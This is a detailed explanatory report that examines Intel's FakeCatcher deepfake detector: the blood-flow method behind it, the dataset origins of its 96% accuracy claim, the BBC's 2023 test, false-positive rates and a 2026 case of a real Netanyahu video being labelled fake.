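# Independent tests and criticism of Intel's FakeCatcher deepfake detector

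## What Intel claimed, and where the 96% figure came from (2019 to 2022)

FakeCatcher is a computer program that labels videos of people's faces as real or fake. Ilke Demir of Intel Labs and Umur Ciftci of Binghamton University designed it, and Intel launched it in November 2022, claiming it was 96% accurate. It is meant to catch deepfakes, videos in which artificial intelligence (AI) has replaced, altered or generated a person's face, mouth movements or voice. Most detectors look for flaws that forgery leaves in the picture, but FakeCatcher measures tiny changes in skin colour, which follow the heartbeat in a living person.

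Many deepfakes of the period were face swaps. *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method. Software finds the face in each frame of a real video, lines it up in a standard position and passes it to a neural network. The network's encoder compresses the face into a list of numbers that keeps the expression and drops the identity. A decoder trained on a different person's face then turns those numbers into that person wearing the same expression. The software warps the new face back into the frame and smooths the edges. A deepfake's driver video is the real recording whose head movements and expressions it copies. In a lip-synced deepfake, only the mouth and voice are fake, and the rest of the video is real.

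Each heartbeat sends blood into the vessels under the skin, which changes the skin's colour by altering how much light it reflects. The eye cannot see the change, but an ordinary camera records it. Estimating blood flow from such a recording is called remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG. The technique comes from medicine, where it lets doctors measure a patient's heart rate without touching them. Intel calls it PPG, which is also the name of the method used in fingertip pulse clips and fitness watches.

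A false positive is a real video that the detector labels fake, and a false negative is a fake video that it labels real. Accuracy is the share of all test videos, real and fake, that the detector labels correctly, so it combines both kinds of error into one figure. That figure therefore depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the videos the detector receives. If a collection has four fakes for every real video, a program that labels everything fake is 80% accurate, even though it gets every real video wrong.

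### From a face to a verdict

The first version of *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci and Demir, 2019) computed a long list of statistics from colour signals in both cheeks and the middle of the face. It then classified videos using a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of examples, rather than a neural network. Demir was then at Facebook. This version labelled 82.55% of videos correctly on a public dataset, Face Forensics, and 77.33% on a set the two researchers had gathered from the internet. In 2020 they revised the paper with a third author, Lijun Yin, who was Ciftci's supervisor. The revised version used a neural network to classify videos and was the source of the 96% figure.

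The revised detector first finds the face in each frame. It takes the middle of the face, which stays usable when the head turns, flattens it into a rectangle and divides the rectangle into 32 equal regions, so that each region follows the same patch of skin from frame to frame. For each region in each frame, it then calculates a single number for the skin's chrominance, the balance between colours. It uses chrominance because a passing shadow dims all colours at once but changes their balance much less.

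The program repeats this for 128 frames in a row, a little over four seconds at the usual 30 frames a second. That gives 32 colour signals, each 128 numbers long. The program then scales the numbers to between 0 and 255 and uses them as the pixels of a small grey picture called the PPG map, which has one row per region and one column per frame.

The program then adds one frequency spectrum for each region, which doubles the map from 32 rows to 64. A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation is slow drift, how much happens at the pace of a pulse and how much is quick flicker. With the spectra added, accuracy rose from 90.66% to 96% on Face Forensics and from 82.69% to 91.07% on the internet videos.

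The network that reads the map is small, with three convolutional layers that pick out local patterns in an image and two further layers that use those patterns to label the segment real or fake. A one-minute video yields about fourteen segments, and the program has to combine their results into one verdict. Ciftci and Demir got better results by pooling the segments' probabilities, which gave less weight to low-confidence segments, than by counting each label as a vote. In the older design, this change alone raised accuracy on Face Forensics from 78.18% to 82.55%.

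The network learns whether the colour signals agree across the face and stay consistent over time. None of these steps tests whether the person on screen has a pulse. In Binghamton University's *Best way to detect 'deepfake' videos?*, Demir explained that in a real video the left and right cheeks "agree that they have the same pulse". She added that deepfakes contain no pulse information at all, a stronger claim that the detector does not need.

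One experiment in the paper, on a single dataset, suggests that the flicker separating real skin from fake comes only partly from blood flow. A heart-rate monitor filters out everything too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat. Ciftci and Demir kept much of that material because it might contain noise from the forging process. They then tested how well different frequency bands could tell an original from its own fake. The band from 1.05 to 3.04 hertz, or 63 to 182 beats a minute, separated 88.51% of the pairs. The band above 4.68 hertz, or more than 280 beats a minute, is too fast for an ordinary heartbeat, yet it separated 94.92%, almost as many as the whole range (95.15%). The test used the older hand-built statistics, so it does not directly show what the network learned.

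The authors still had an argument for using the colour signals. They trained their small network on plain video frames, cropped faces and PPG maps from the internet videos, and it scored 46.89%, 54.56% and 87.62% respectively. Bigger image-reading networks did better than the small one, but the best of them still scored nearly nine points below FakeCatcher. This is real evidence that PPG maps make the task easier, but the training set had about 85 videos, which gives an image-reading network few faces to learn from.

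### The dataset behind the figure

The 96% is the revised detector's score on the Face Forensics dataset. *FaceForensics* (2018) describes how the dataset's 1,004 clips were chosen. The researchers searched YouTube for videos with tags such as "newscaster", kept those in which a face stayed in view for more than 300 frames, and removed by hand any clips with poor footage or obstructed faces. All the fakes come from one generator, Face2Face, which keeps the person in the video but redraws the face with expressions from another recording.

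These are easy conditions for a program that needs steady, well-exposed skin. Ciftci and Demir described Face Forensics as "a clean dataset perfect for initial experiments". In their conclusion, they called the 96% "constrained" accuracy to distinguish it from the result on videos in the wild, which come from the internet and have uncontrolled quality, lighting, movement and method of forgery.

A score of 96% was not unusual on this material. *FaceForensics* tested seven other detectors on it, and all seven exceeded 97% on uncompressed video. The best of them, XceptionNet, scored 98.13% after light compression and 87.81% after heavy compression. The comparison is rough because those detectors judged single frames, while FakeCatcher judges whole videos.

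The 2020 paper also reports a higher figure, 99.39%, but for a different task, in which the program receives an original video and its fake and has to identify which is which. People who come across a suspicious clip online don't have the original to compare it with. When Ciftci and Demir used the same kind of measurement to classify videos one at a time, accuracy fell to 68.93%, so they built a more elaborate method.

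They also tested the finished detector on other collections. FaceForensics++ is the larger successor to Face Forensics, with fakes from four generators. Celeb-DF holds 590 real interview clips of 59 celebrities and 5,639 face swaps between them. UADFV is an early set of 49 real and 49 fake videos. The researchers' own Deep Fakes Dataset consists of 142 videos, 32 minutes in all, from news articles, media sites and research presentations. They paired each fake with its original or, when they could not find it, with a similar real video, such as a real award speech to match a fake one.

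| Training videos | Test videos | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Face Forensics | Face Forensics | 96% |
| FaceForensics++ | FaceForensics++ | 94.65% |
| Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF | 91.50% |
| Deep Fakes Dataset | Deep Fakes Dataset | 91.07% |
| FaceForensics++ | UADFV | 97.92% |
| FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | 86.48% |
| Deep Fakes Dataset | Face Forensics | 86.34% |
| Deep Fakes Dataset | Celeb-DF | 85.13% |
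| FaceForensics++ | Deep Fakes Dataset | 84.51% |
| Celeb-DF | FaceForensics++ | 83.10% |
| Celeb-DF | Deep Fakes Dataset | 82.39% |
| Deep Fakes Dataset | FaceForensics++ | 80.60% |
| Face Forensics | Deep Fakes Dataset | 67.61% |

In the top four rows, the training and test videos come from the same collection, and accuracy stays above 91%. FaceForensics++ has four fakes for each original, so labelling every video fake would score 80%, less than 15 points below the reported 94.65%. The 91.07% comes from a small test set, 40% of the researchers' 142 videos, and fits 51 correct answers out of 56. The usual 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 81% to 96%.

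The remaining rows are closer to what a newsroom would face, because they show how the detector performed on collections it had never seen. Eight of the nine results are below 87%. The lowest matters most for Intel's figure, because it came from training on Face Forensics, the source of the 96%. After that training, the detector labelled 67.61% of the Deep Fakes Dataset correctly. That is 46 mistakes in 142 videos, on a roughly balanced set where random guessing would produce about 71. Training on FaceForensics++ instead cut the mistakes to 22.

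Ciftci and Demir reasonably concluded that their detector learns more from a small, varied set than from a large, uniform one. Variety of generators is part of the reason, but probably not all of it. In another test, they trained on three of the four generators in FaceForensics++ and tested on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. Accuracy was between 93.75% and 96.25% for three of the generators and 81.25% for NeuralTextures, which works on a different principle. So an unfamiliar forgery method did not always lower accuracy. Videos from the internet also differ from Face Forensics in lighting, resolution, compression and movement, and any of these could account for some of the 46 mistakes.

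Li and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that high scores on the early datasets might not predict how well detectors would handle deepfakes circulating online, because the fakes in those datasets had obvious visual flaws. Their own dataset, Celeb-DF, was also limited because it used only one forgery method. Its successor, *Celeb-DF++* (2025), acknowledges that such a dataset cannot show how well a detector generalises.

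### The announcement and the first doubts

Intel announced FakeCatcher on Monday 14 November 2022. It said the product could detect fake videos with 96% accuracy and return results in milliseconds, making it the "world's first" real-time deepfake detector. It also said FakeCatcher could analyse 72 video streams at once on a server with Intel's Xeon processors. Intel first wrote that it had "developed" FakeCatcher, wording that survives in TechPowerUp's *Intel Introduces Real-Time Deepfake Detector* (2022). Intel amended its own page a day later to better describe the collaboration with Binghamton, and that page uses "productized" instead.

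Intel did not say which dataset the 96% came from. The link to Face Forensics is a safe inference because the number exactly matches the paper's headline result, and the product Demir described to VentureBeat, with 32 locations on the face and a network trained on PPG maps, uses the paper's design. Readers of the announcement could not have known that the figure came from screened clips and one generator, or that the same paper reported 91.07% for videos in the wild. The phrase "detect fake videos with a 96% accuracy rate" could also be misread as a promise to catch 96 fakes in 100, although accuracy also counts real videos classified correctly. Binghamton University had already made this mistake in its own article, where the text gives an accuracy above 90% but the picture caption says the tool detects over 90% of altered videos.

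"Milliseconds" can describe the computing time once the footage is available, but a detector that reads 128 frames at a time must first have about four seconds of video. Intel contrasted its speed with apps that keep users waiting for hours, but did not compare it with particular rivals. One obvious candidate was Microsoft's Video Authenticator, which had already been released and gives a percentage chance that a photo or video is fake, as Trinh and Liu noted in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (2021).

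Intel proposed that social media platforms could use FakeCatcher to stop people from uploading harmful deepfakes, news organisations could check footage before broadcasting it, and nonprofits could offer detection to everyone. Intel told AI Business, for its article *Intel Labs*, that potential users of all these kinds had shown interest. If a platform blocks uploads automatically, each false positive blocks a genuine video, so the conditions under which the detector fails mattered from the start.

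Two industry analysts asked about those conditions within days. In TechTarget's *Intel deepfake detector raises questions*, Darin Stewart of the research firm Gartner called the approach clever but wondered how much it depended on the position of the face, and whether it would work on someone in profile. Rowan Curran of Forrester, another research firm, pointed out that nobody had shown whether lighting mattered or whether the detector worked for people of all racial and ethnic backgrounds. He told VentureBeat that FakeCatcher could be a significant step forward if its accuracy did not depend on skin tone, lighting or the amount of visible skin.

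FakeCatcher's designers had already partly addressed lighting and pose in *How Do the Hearts of Deep Fakes Beat?* (2020), a follow-up on tracing deepfakes to their generators. They wrote that biological signals are sensitive to facial movement, changes in light and anything that covers the face.

Skin tone was also a reasonable concern, because melanin absorbs light and a camera picks up a weaker pulse from darker skin. Dasari, Prakash and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of biases in remote photoplethysmography methods*, had examined the problem more than a year before the launch. Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025), in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, quote their results for chrominance methods, the family to which FakeCatcher's signals belong. The average error was 5.2 beats a minute on lighter skin and 14.1 on the darkest. Because of this problem, *Validity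 and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* included only white participants in the experiment that measured heart rate solely by webcam.

The detector checks whether regions of a face agree, so it may tolerate a weaker signal than a doctor would need to measure a heart rate. Only a test on people of different skin tones could settle that. Intel told TechTarget that it had run one, on a "sample data set", and had found no significant difference between genders or skin colours. It did not give the size of the sample, the number of dark-skinned people in it or the error rates. Without these, Intel's answer is weak evidence, because a small sample can hide a large difference. The Celeb-DF data set, for example, is 88.1% Caucasian, and its 59 celebrities include four African Americans. Trinh and Liu used larger, balanced sets of faces to test three detectors that do not use blood flow,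 and found error rates that differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups.

There is no breakdown by gender or skin colour in the 2020 paper, the announcement, or *Certified Human*, a later Intel promotional page that repeats the 96%. Intel's page about its research into trusted media gives accuracies for a separate detector that examines people's gaze, with the dataset named beside each one, but has no figures for FakeCatcher.

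## The BBC test of July 2023

Eight months after the launch, the BBC asked to try FakeCatcher, and Intel agreed. James Clayton, the BBC's North America technology reporter, tested the system on a dozen or so clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Some were real, and the rest were deepfakes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The BBC presented the results in *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos* and in Clayton's report for the technology programme *Click*. TheTVDB's *AI at Wimbledon* (2023) dates the *Click* report to 22 July.

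FakeCatcher correctly labelled all but one of the deepfakes, most of which were lip-synced. But it also labelled genuine footage as fake several times. The BBC concluded that the technology had potential but "has a way to go yet".

The BBC gave two reasons for the mistakes. Blood flow is harder to detect in more pixelated video, and the system ignores sound, so it flagged some clips with voices that were fairly obviously real. Pixelation could well cause such errors, but the BBC did not report whether the flagged clips were more pixelated than the others. The lack of audio explains less, because it removes a clue that might have corrected the mistake but does not make a real face look fake.

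The version the BBC tested may also have differed from the one in the 2020 paper. Demir told Clayton that the system checks eye movements as well as blood flow, because the eyes in a deepfake tend to point in different directions. The paper's detector did not use gaze. If Intel combined the two methods, either could have caused the false positives. But gaze is unlikely to explain the successes, because the eyes in a lip-synced deepfake come from the real recording.

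When the BBC suggested that calling a genuine video fake could do harm, Demir replied that declaring a video fake is different from warning "be careful, this may be fake". The BBC took her to mean that the system is deliberately cautious, flagging some real videos to avoid missing deepfakes. Ciftci and Demir had made a similar argument in their paper, on the condition that the people checking the flagged videos could keep up.

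Her distinction would be a good defence if FakeCatcher had flagged the real clips with low confidence. The detector in the paper calculates a probability for each video, and a 55% chance of fakery should be treated differently from a 99% chance. But the BBC published no scores, so its readers could not tell whether the false alarms were borderline.

### Where the deepfakes came from

The BBC did not name its source at MIT, but its description of the clips closely fits the collection presented in *The Presidential Deepfakes Dataset* (Sankaranarayanan, Groh et al., 2021), which has 32 clips of Trump and Biden, 16 real and 16 fake. Matthew Groh, one of the paper's two joint first authors, had since moved to Northwestern University, and the BBC interviewed him as an outside expert on deepfakes. The article does not mention his work on the dataset. The BBC said that it "mostly" chose lip-synced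 fakes, whereas every fake in the dataset is lip-synced, so some of the BBC's clips may have come from elsewhere.

To make the fakes, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wrote political statements in each president's style and hired voice actors to read them. The program Wav2Lip then altered the mouth in existing footage to match their recordings. The researchers wanted material closer to the persuasive political videos that spread on social media, because earlier datasets mostly showed unknown people in uneventful scenes.

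All 32 clips are 15 to 30 seconds long and show one speaker, filmed with a nearly still camera. The length and stillness suit FakeCatcher, but the resolution of 854 by 480 pixels is less suitable. If the BBC also took its real clips from this set, camera movement is a poor explanation for the false positives, and low resolution is a better one.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had already used the same dataset to test the detector that won the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a competition with more than 2,000 entries. It labelled 22 of the 32 clips correctly, or 69%. It wrongly flagged three of the 16 real clips and missed seven of the 16 fakes, six of which showed Trump. FakeCatcher, by contrast, did poorly on the real clips in the BBC test.

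People did considerably better than the competition winner, as long as they could hear the clips. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues showed the dataset to 501 recruited participants, told them that half the speeches were fake, and gave them the right answer after each one. With sound, participants correctly identified 85% of the real videos and 87% of the deepfakes.

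The same experiment supports the BBC's point about audio. Participants' accuracy was 86% for video with sound, 81% for sound alone and 64% for silent video without subtitles. The silent result is the fairer comparison for a program that cannot process audio, although the participants had the advantage of knowing what both presidents look like when they speak.

Sound may help less with newer fakes. In a second experiment, Groh and colleagues remade the deepfakes with 2023 software, using voice actors for one set and synthetic voices for another. Participants caught 83% of the fakes with voice actors but 72% of those with synthetic voices.

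### What a dozen clips can show

The BBC did not publish a list of its clips or say how many were real, so its results do not provide a false positive rate. Even with full counts, the rate would be very uncertain. The following hypothetical figures assume that there were 12 clips, six real and six fake, and that "several" means three.

| Hypothetical clips | Labelled fake | Labelled real |
|---|---|---|
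| 6 deepfakes | 5 | 1 |
| 6 real videos | 3 | 3 |

FakeCatcher wrongly flagged three of the six real clips as fake, a false positive rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 81%. The good result on deepfakes would be almost as uncertain, since five out of six gives an interval of about 44% to 97%.

The result would not firmly establish that the detector could tell real videos from deepfakes, because a detector that also calls many real videos fake can catch most deepfakes by chance. A program that picked eight of the 12 clips at random and called them fake would catch at least five of the six deepfakes about 27% of the time.

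The same hypothetical result, four mistakes in 12 clips, is more informative about Intel's headline figure of 96% accuracy. A detector that accurate would make that many mistakes in only about one in 1,000 such tests, and a detector with 91% accuracy would do so in about one in 55. These odds assume a random sample, but journalists chose the clips, and all of them showed one of two men. Still, the BBC's description gives good reason to doubt that the 96% applied to videos like these. The BBC reported that FakeCatcher flagged real videos as fake but not how often, so we can't calculate a replacement figure from its account.

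The use of lip-synced deepfakes also made FakeCatcher's successes hard to interpret. Much of the skin in such a clip comes from the real recording, so it could still show the president's pulse. FakeCatcher may have detected a mismatch between the altered part of the face and the rest, or it may have reacted to poor picture quality. Testing each deepfake's source footage too would have helped to separate these explanations, because if the original passed and the altered version failed, the alteration would be the likely reason. The BBC did not report such a comparison.

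The test had limits, but it reported the two kinds of error separately. Biometric Update's article on the BBC report, *Intel shows its FakeCatcher but deepfake's challenge might be too big*, repeated Binghamton University's earlier mistake of treating the 96% figure as the share of fakes caught.

### Groh's objection and Intel's "wild" test

Groh told the BBC that he did not doubt the statistics from Intel's initial evaluation, but questioned whether they were "relevant to real world contexts". The BBC made a similar point using its test earlier that year of Clearview AI, a facial recognition system. Clearview's performance was impressive, but it had more difficulty with pixelated pictures and faces turned to the side.

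The BBC also gave examples of deepfakes that might occur in practice, two of which would be especially hard for FakeCatcher. One was a two-second clip in a political advert, less than half the length of video that the paper's detector processes at a time. The other was a video in which only the voice is fake, so a program that doesn't analyse sound would have nothing to detect.

Responding to doubts about real-world use, Intel told the BBC that FakeCatcher had a success rate of 91% in a "wild" test. Intel had mentioned similar testing at launch, telling TechTarget that the technology was mostly accurate on deepfakes with varied movement, resolution and compression. The BBC's account of the test does not match the published research.

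According to the BBC, Intel had put together 140 fake videos and their real counterparts, or about 280 videos. Ciftci and Demir describe a collection of 142 videos, counting real and fake together. This appears to be the same collection, since the paper reports a matching score of 91.07% on it. The difference could be a simple misunderstanding, because the paper's introduction mentions "over 140 online videos" in a collection named the Deep Fakes Dataset. Intel might instead have doubled the collection after 2020, but then it would be a coincidence that the score stayed at 91%.

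If the 91% is the paper's figure, either description makes the test sound larger than it was, because the researchers tested on only about 56 videos. In their results, the detector correctly classified 96.89% of the fakes but only 85.26% of the real videos, which means it wrongly flagged about one real video in seven. At that rate, a test of six real clips would produce three or more false positives about once in 22 attempts. The BBC's result was therefore worse than the paper's figures would suggest, but bad luck can't be ruled out.

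Groh and other researchers did not think it was good enough for Intel to set its own test, and Groh said he would love to evaluate such systems himself. The complaint has some force even if everyone at Intel acted in good faith, because the people who designed the detector also chose the videos and trained the network on part of the same collection. Intel's researchers released the dataset for academic use, so outsiders can examine the videos, but they would also need access to Intel's product to check it.

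Detectors other than Intel's also need outside evaluation. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* found that most online detection tools come with too little information about how they were developed for users to judge the results.

### The search for other outside tests

A search up to December 2026 found no other outside tests of FakeCatcher itself. Several later publications could be mistaken for such tests because they include FakeCatcher in a comparison or rebuild part of its method.

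*Identifying Rhythmic Patterns for Face Forgery Detection and Categorization* (2022) lists FakeCatcher in a table of competing detectors, with accuracies of 94.87%, 96.37%, 95.75% and 89.12% on four kinds of fake. Ciftci and Demir, who developed FakeCatcher, had already published the same four numbers. A new test would be very unlikely to match all of them to the second decimal place, so the table almost certainly repeats the developers' results.

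*Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) builds PPG maps by FakeCatcher's method, but it uses 64 frames per map instead of 128 and feeds the maps to different neural networks. Its results apply to that reconstruction and cannot confirm or refute Intel's figure for the product.

The most thorough outside study of pulse-based detectors has the same limitation. In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) built classifiers that share the design of published detectors but state that these are not the original systems. The only published detector they could run was DeepFakesON-Phys, a different program from FakeCatcher that also looks for a heartbeat.

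Columbia Journalism Review describes a February 2024 comparison of deepfake detectors popular in newsrooms, carried out by two researchers at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. The article names five of the tools, including Hive Moderation and Deepware Scanner, but not FakeCatcher.

Much of the material for a better test already exists. In July 2024, Groh and colleagues archived the clips from their human experiments online as *Stimuli for "Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes"* (2024), though only approved users can open the files. Anyone with access to both the clips and Intel's software could compare FakeCatcher directly with the human participants. The 16 real clips in the original dataset would still be too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. If FakeCatcher labeled eight of them fake, the 95% interval would be about 28% to 72%. Estimating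 a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take about 100 real clips.

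## Why real videos were flagged, and what false alarms cost

The BBC's false positives fit a weakness that FakeCatcher's designers had reported three years earlier. In their 2020 paper, Ciftci and Demir gave separate accuracies for real and fake videos on nine test sets, and the detector was less accurate on the real videos in all nine. Results for four of the nine appear below.

| Test videos | Real videos labelled correctly | Fakes labelled correctly | All videos |
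|---|---|---|---|
| Face Forensics | 94.24% | 97.75% | 96% |
| FaceForensics++ | 88.25% | 96.25% | 94.65% |
| Deep Fakes Dataset (in the wild) | 85.26% | 96.89% | 91.07% |
| Celeb-DF | 76.40% | 99.41% | 91.50% |

The false positive rate was about 6% on Face Forensics, 15% on the in-the-wild videos and 24% on Celeb-DF. Overall accuracy was nearly the same on the last two, at 91.07% and 91.50%, despite the gap of about nine points in their false positive rates. The authors described a "slight general tendency" towards false positives. That is fair for Face Forensics but understates it on Celeb-DF, where the percentages correspond to 42 of 178 real videos flagged and two of 340 fakes missed.

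### Why the mistakes fall on real videos

The colour change from a heartbeat is faint and easily hidden by other changes. When someone turns their head or walks under a lamp, the light on each cheek changes by far more. Ciftci and Demir found that the real segments their older, hand-built version misclassified as fake contained camera movement, other motion or uneven light. Partly for this reason, they divided the face into 32 regions, expecting a disturbance to spoil the signal in some regions and leave the rest in agreement.

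The new version still flagged real videos, which the researchers blamed on head movement, lighting, colour artefacts (false colours that come from the recording, not the skin) and other changes in the surroundings. They also wrote that features of the new design "negate these side effects", but this is hard to reconcile with the 15% false positive rate they measured on internet videos with those features in place.

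Poor footage is more likely to make FakeCatcher misjudge a real video than a fake one. FakeCatcher looks for signs that a video is authentic. Bad light or movement can hide those signs in a real video, but a fake lacks them anyway. Two odd videos in the paper fit this pattern, though two examples prove little. The face-finding software scored only 3% on one, a fake, and FakeCatcher still classified it as fake with 99.97% confidence. The software scored 17% on the other, a real video with its frames out of order, and FakeCatcher classified it as real with only 65% confidence.

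Celeb-DF added another problem because its fakes far outnumber its real videos. Ciftci and Demir gave the ratio as 6.34 to one, which matches the figures in *DeepFakes and Beyond* (2020), a survey of the field. It lists 5,639 fakes and 890 real videos, including 300 real videos added to the original set of interviews. Removing the official test videos leaves 5,299 fakes and 712 real videos for training, or more than seven to one. A network trained on that mixture tends to answer "fake" when the signal is unclear, because that was usually the right answer in training.

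Results on FaceForensics++ provide a rough check on this explanation. Accuracy on real videos averaged 92.7% when Ciftci and Demir handled the dataset's four generators separately, with equal numbers of real and fake test videos, but fell to 88.25% when they pooled the generators, with four fakes for each real video. The drop fits the explanation, although the pooled task was also harder because the network had to learn four kinds of forgery at once.

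Imbalanced training data can't fully explain the false alarms. The Deep Fakes Dataset was roughly balanced, but the detector still flagged about one real video in seven. Celeb-DF's real clips were also hard to classify, because Li and colleagues had gathered interviews with widely varying lighting, head angles and face sizes.

### What blur does to the verdict

Ciftci and Demir tested the effect of picture quality directly by blurring the Celeb-DF videos. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a square around it. A larger square, or kernel, makes the picture blurrier. A median filter instead uses the middle value in the square.

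| Kernel | Accuracy after Gaussian blur | Accuracy after median filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.50% | 91.50% |
| 3x3 | 91.31% | 88.41% |
| 5x5 | 88.61% | 83.01% |
| 7x7 | 85.13% | 71.42% |
| 9x9 | 70.84% | 65.44% |
| 11x11 | 65.44% | 65.25% |

Under the heaviest blur, FakeCatcher scored about 65%, which is probably no better than labelling every video fake. The official Celeb-DF test set has 178 real videos and 340 fakes, according to *Deepfake Detection* (2022), a survey that used the same set. Ciftci and Demir almost certainly used it too, because every accuracy in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 518. A program that labelled all 518 videos fake would get 340 right, or 65.6%. FakeCatcher got 339 right under the heaviest Gaussian blur and 338 under the heaviest median filter.

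The detector was probably calling almost everything fake, including the real videos. This is an inference, because Ciftci and Demir did not publish separate accuracies for the blurred real and fake videos, and another mixture of mistakes could produce the same totals. But in three of the ten blurred tests, the detector's score was within two videos of what it would get by calling every video fake, which would be an odd coincidence otherwise.

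The paper describes accuracy as relatively unaffected by Gaussian blur up to a 7x7 kernel. At that level, the detector classified 441 videos correctly. Even if it caught every fake, it must have passed at least 101 real videos, so it flagged at most 77 real ones, or 43%. The true figure could be much lower, but the total alone can't rule out a serious problem with real videos.

The researchers dismissed heavier blur because, they argued, it alters a picture so much that its authenticity no longer matters. That may be reasonable for a research benchmark, but authenticity matters a great deal to a witness whose only recording of an event is a poor one. The results also undercut the paper's conclusion that FakeCatcher works regardless of video quality. They lend some support to the BBC's explanation that pixelation hides blood flow, although blur and pixelation degrade a picture differently.

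### How many flags would be correct

The chance that a flag is correct depends on how common fakes are among the videos checked, as well as on the detector. If a platform checked 10,000 videos of faces, of which 100 were fake, and the error rates from the in-the-wild test carried over, FakeCatcher would catch about 97 of the fakes. It would also flag 14.74% of the 9,900 real videos, or about 1,459. About 6% of its flags (97 of 1,556) would be correct.

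| Fakes among 10,000 videos | Fakes caught | Real videos flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 1,459 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 969 | 1,327 | 42% |
| 5,000 | 4,845 | 737 | 87% |

The detector is the same in every row. What changes is the number of real videos available for it to get wrong.

Assuming that the error rates carry over favors the detector in at least one respect, because it had trained on part of the same collection and its accuracy usually fell on collections it had never seen. The false positive rate is also uncertain because it comes from only about 28 real videos, of which the detector flagged about four. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 31%. If 100 of 10,000 videos were fake, 15% of the flags would be correct at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one. With the error rates from Face Forensics, whose clips were hand-picked, also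 only 15% of the flags would be correct.

A platform could reduce false alarms by acting only on videos the detector rates as very likely to be fake, but it would then miss more fakes. If one video in 100 is fake, half of the flags would be correct only if the false positive rate fell from about 15% to about 1% and the detector still caught as many fakes. Ciftci and Demir published one pair of error rates for each dataset, so readers can't work out from their paper how many fakes a stricter setting would miss.

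An audit of image detectors by NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, illustrates the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and catching fakes. Hive and Sightengine were the only tools that never misidentified an authentic image, but they also performed worst on one of the audit's detection tasks. These tools examine still images, so their scores don't measure FakeCatcher's performance, but buyers of any detector face the same trade-off.

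### When a person checks each flag

Ciftci and Demir defended false positives on the grounds that some systems have a second, manual check. In such a system, a person can clear a real video that the program flagged by mistake, but a missed fake gets through for good. They called FakeCatcher a good candidate for use in production on this basis. They cautioned, however, that too many false positives could overwhelm the checkers, who would end up examining everything by hand.

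Whether a user could meet that condition depends on what the detector is for. Intel's first example was screening uploads to social media. Most uploads are presumably real, so a platform would be nearer the top row of the table than the bottom. Spending five minutes checking each of the 1,556 flags would take about 130 hours and uncover 97 fakes. Without a checker, the platform would block 15 genuine videos for every deepfake it stopped. Intel's announcement did not mention a human check.

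The defence works much better for a newsroom, Intel's second example. Journalists check few clips, and those tend to look suspicious already. If an editor ran 20 such clips through the detector and half were fake, it would catch nearly all ten fakes and wrongly flag one or two real clips. Someone could then check every flagged clip by finding out who filmed it and whether the place matches other pictures. Demir's idea of a warning instead of a verdict would suit that editor. A false alarm can still do harm, because the newsroom may hold back genuine footage until the story is over.

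The manual check also has to be more reliable than a quick second look. Which? (2026), the British consumer magazine, showed members of the public real and fake videos, and 70% failed to identify all of them correctly. People may judge individual clips more accurately than this figure suggests, because a single mistake counted as failure. Those who judge each clip with 90% accuracy would make at least one mistake in a set of ten about 65% of the time. But a checker who is wrong about one clip in ten, and knows a machine has already called the clip fake, is a weak safeguard for the person who filmed it.

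### A real video that a detector called fake

In March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that Israel was hiding his death with AI-generated videos. Many posts pointed to a press conference on 12 March in which he seemed to have six fingers, an illusion caused by the shape and lighting of his palm. On 15 March he posted a video from a café in Jerusalem in which he held up both hands. One detection tool labelled it "96.9 percent AI-generated", according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP. Other tools reached the opposite conclusion, but conspiracy theorists shared the result that supported their claim.

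The evidence that the video was real is strong. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the café had posted its own pictures of the visit and that its interior matched earlier footage. The deepfake detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the sound or the picture. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results but disproved a claim that a screen in the café showed the year 2024.

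WITNESS, the human rights organisation, passed the video to three further teams of experts. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, reports that all three teams judged the video very likely authentic. Some of their tools flagged pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the blurred background and smooth skin came from a phone's portrait mode. A person who ran one of those tools at home would have seen the warning without the experts' explanation.

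The false label added to a rumour that had already started. Tuquero counted 218,580 uses of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six social media platforms from 9 to 17 March, a period that began six days before the café video. Grok, the chatbot on X, also called the video a deepfake, and many people thought the same because they misread marks left by compression. No one can say how much of the doubt came from the 96.9% figure. But people treated a genuine recording, made to end the rumour, as evidence for it, and Netanyahu posted two more videos in the next two days to show that he was alive.

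A prime minister can keep producing videos, and one of Netanyahu's also showed the US ambassador to Israel, but someone who films an air strike usually has only one recording. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that human rights groups now have footage authenticated in advance because they expect opponents to dismiss it as AI. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone can dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. A detector's false positive gives people who do this a score to cite.

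Neither Chopra nor Chowdhury mentions FakeCatcher, and nothing indicates that the tool behind the 96.9% figure measured blood flow. The case still weakens Demir's distinction between a verdict and a warning, at least outside a newsroom, because people who wanted the video to be fake treated the tool's percentage as proof.

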